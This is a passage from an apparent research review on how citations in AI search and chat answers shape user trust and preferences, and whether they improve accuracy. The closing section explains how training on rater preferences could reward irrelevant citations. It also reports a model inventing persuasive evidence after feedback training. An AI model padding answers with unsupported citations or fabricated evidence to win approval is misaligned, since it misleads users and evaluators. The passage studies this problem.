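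| Version | Trust, compared with a plain AI answer | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Same text, presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Colours marking more and less certain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |

Links raised trust slightly, by less than a tenth of a point. The effect is probably real, since a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if links did nothing. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

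For seven of the questions, the researchers also made a version with one bad link, either broken or leading to an irrelevant page. People trusted these answers only 0.02 points less than the same answers with good links, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than that, because only one link per answer was bad and the text stayed the same. The data are also consistent with a true drop of about 0.05, more than half of the trust gained from having links.

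One of the answers contained a mistake that Li and Aral had not planted. Google's answer about fighting inflation included higher government spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", so anyone who read the title could have spotted the problem. Li and Aral left this answer out of the comparison between good and bad links because its reference was already wrong, but they kept it in the comparison between links and no links. It was one of only three answers for which links clearly raised trust.

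People trust an answer less when all its citations are irrelevant than when they are relevant. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had no citations, one or five. The citations were either Google results for the text of the answer or random links from other participants' questions. Even random citations raised trust, though by less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised it no more than one.

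The random links seem to have raised ratings mainly among people who did not check them. People who checked rated answers with random links 7.55 on average and answers with no citations 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance. However, people chose whether to check, and those who were already suspicious may have checked more.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) found similarly small effects in an experiment in which 5,151 people read answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Sources and confidence labels influenced people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right, which readers outside an experiment may never find out.

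### Preferring answers with more citations

*Search Arena* studied choices between answers instead of trust ratings. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people could ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models with web search, and vote for the better one. They collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks, then estimated how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning, using the same kind of formula as WebGPT's reward model.

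Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. A lead of one unit in either kind, on the researchers' standardised scale, raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

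These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge. Longer answers also won more often and have room for more citations, so length may explain some of the association. Some citations labelled irrelevant were near misses, such as a page on a closely related subject. Still, the results suggest that voters rarely checked whether citations supported the answer. If they had, answers with irrelevant citations should have lost votes.

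Answers did slightly better when they cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia. In the losing answers that the researchers read, the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not recent enough.

In their 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues found an apparent conflict between usefulness and accurate citation. Their 34 annotators rated how helpful each answer was, from 1 to 5, before examining its citations.

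| Search engine | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. However, it is based on only four systems, whose usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points, and Bing Chat accounts for much of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying is the cause. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased pages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but it didn't answer the question. If this explanation is right, people preferred answers that addressed their question, and the systems that wrote more freely also strayed further from their sources.

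### How often readers open the sources

Readers open few of the sources cited for them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview and collected the overviews in April, when some may have changed. Many Google searches are also about things that hardly need checking.

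People who were paying more attention to the answers checked citations more often, but still rarely. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, they checked 9.8% of the answers that had citations, where hovering over a citation to see its address counted as checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat products. Even with those instructions, the students clicked only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate for any product. Their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

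*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports logs from Asta, an assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers for researchers, who might be expected to check more than other people. The click-through rate was 5.5% for written reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% for those it rated as low quality. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, the lower-rated reports might have attracted more clicks, so users may instead have been looking for papers to read.

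Clicks on references don't capture all the checking people do. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US users of AI, most said they verify answers at least some of the time, often by looking elsewhere. But people can also assume the system has already checked the answer. One person they interviewed took a high confidence label to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

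These rates limit how much references can help. Suppose 100 people read a false claim with a citation that doesn't support it. If ten open the cited page and all ten notice the problem, the reference has helped them. For the other 90, the link makes the false claim look slightly more trustworthy. A reader who notices the error can protect others by reporting it, but a chat answer often has only one reader.

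### Whether sources make judgments more accurate

The clearest evidence that references help comes from experiments that measured accuracy instead of trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. The table shows how often they answered correctly when the model was wrong.

| What came with the model's answer | People's accuracy when the model was wrong |
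|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

Sources alone raised accuracy by ten points, though people still got more than two thirds of these questions wrong. Adding an explanation removed most of the gain. This matters for browsing agents because a cited report usually combines sources with a fluent explanation. According to the paper, junk sources or broken links would presumably not help.

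*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) gives further evidence that references help people judge answers. People who saw web search results with a model's answers rated invented content as less accurate than people who saw no results. In one of the two versions with search results, they also rated genuine content as more accurate.

These results are compatible with those of Li and Aral, who did not measure accuracy. References can make people slightly more trusting overall while helping those who read them catch mistakes. Which effect is larger depends on how many people read the evidence and how easily they can find the relevant part.

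### Displays that make checking easier

Showing the evidence beside a claim can get more people to check it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked people to check facts that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. For example, one placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. People received the whole article, the three paragraphs that best matched the extracted fact, or an explanation by a language model.

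People checked facts faster with the paragraphs than with the whole article, and with similar accuracy. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more wrong facts. The whole article may still be better for more complex facts. The test put explanations at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the researchers had told the model to justify each fact, including the wrong ones. It also favored the paragraphs, because a separate search program chose them. A browsing agent that selects its own passages may leave out those that contradict its answer.

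Links to evidence can also help people judge claims that don't come from the web. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made claims about data, and its citations opened a small window showing the steps of the analysis. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the program code, probably because the steps were easier to read.

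Highlighting may also help. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a model's answers to mathematics and reading questions, and they took nearly 25% less time when the software highlighted the facts that an answer relied on. However, the paper cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate, so the benefit depends on which passages are highlighted.

Colours can also warn readers about doubtful statements. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* that people relied too much on a search assistant when it was wrong, and that colour-coded highlighting helped them detect the errors. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting made people trust answers less. A developer who measured only trust or satisfaction might therefore remove a feature that improves decisions.

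Putting more evidence on the screen can also make an interface harder to use. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks answers about scientific papers into claims and shows the evidence for each. Most participants saw the need for such checks, but some found the display too cluttered for a laptop, with windows that showed only a line or two at a time.

### What raters could teach a model

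If people prefer answers that appear to be backed by evidence, training on their preferences could teach a model to create that appearance. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which trained a browsing agent on such preferences and then measured its citations.

The *Search Arena* coefficients show how this could happen. Suppose a reward model learned exactly those preferences, and two answers differ only in their citations. The first has an extra unit of supporting citations and scores 0.29, while the second has an extra unit of irrelevant citations and scores 0.27. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is 50.5%, which is almost even. Adding another unit of irrelevant citations to the second answer would raise its score to 0.54 and its predicted chance of being preferred to 56%.

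Rejection sampling would then tend to choose answers with more citations, and reinforcement learning would make such answers more common. Irrelevant citations are also easier to produce, because the agent can cite any page it has already found instead of searching for one that supports the claim.

A real reward model scores the whole answer and might learn to recognise irrelevant citations if the people who trained it penalised them. WebGPT's labellers, who saw the quotes, probably rewarded irrelevant citations less than *Search Arena*'s voters did, but they could still have rewarded one-sided evidence.

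The nearest direct evidence comes from the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, which did not involve web search. Their model invented evidence both before and after training on human feedback. The evidence it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. People found the later inventions more convincing, and in one case made-up statistics left people very confident in a wrong answer.

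Some language models are also too lenient when they replace the raters. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, three of the eight models tested as judges had a higher pass rate for factual support than the reference labels, while others rejected many good citations. Two judges can have similar overall accuracy but err in opposite directions, so a developer who compares only accuracy could pick the one that rewards citations that don't support their claims.
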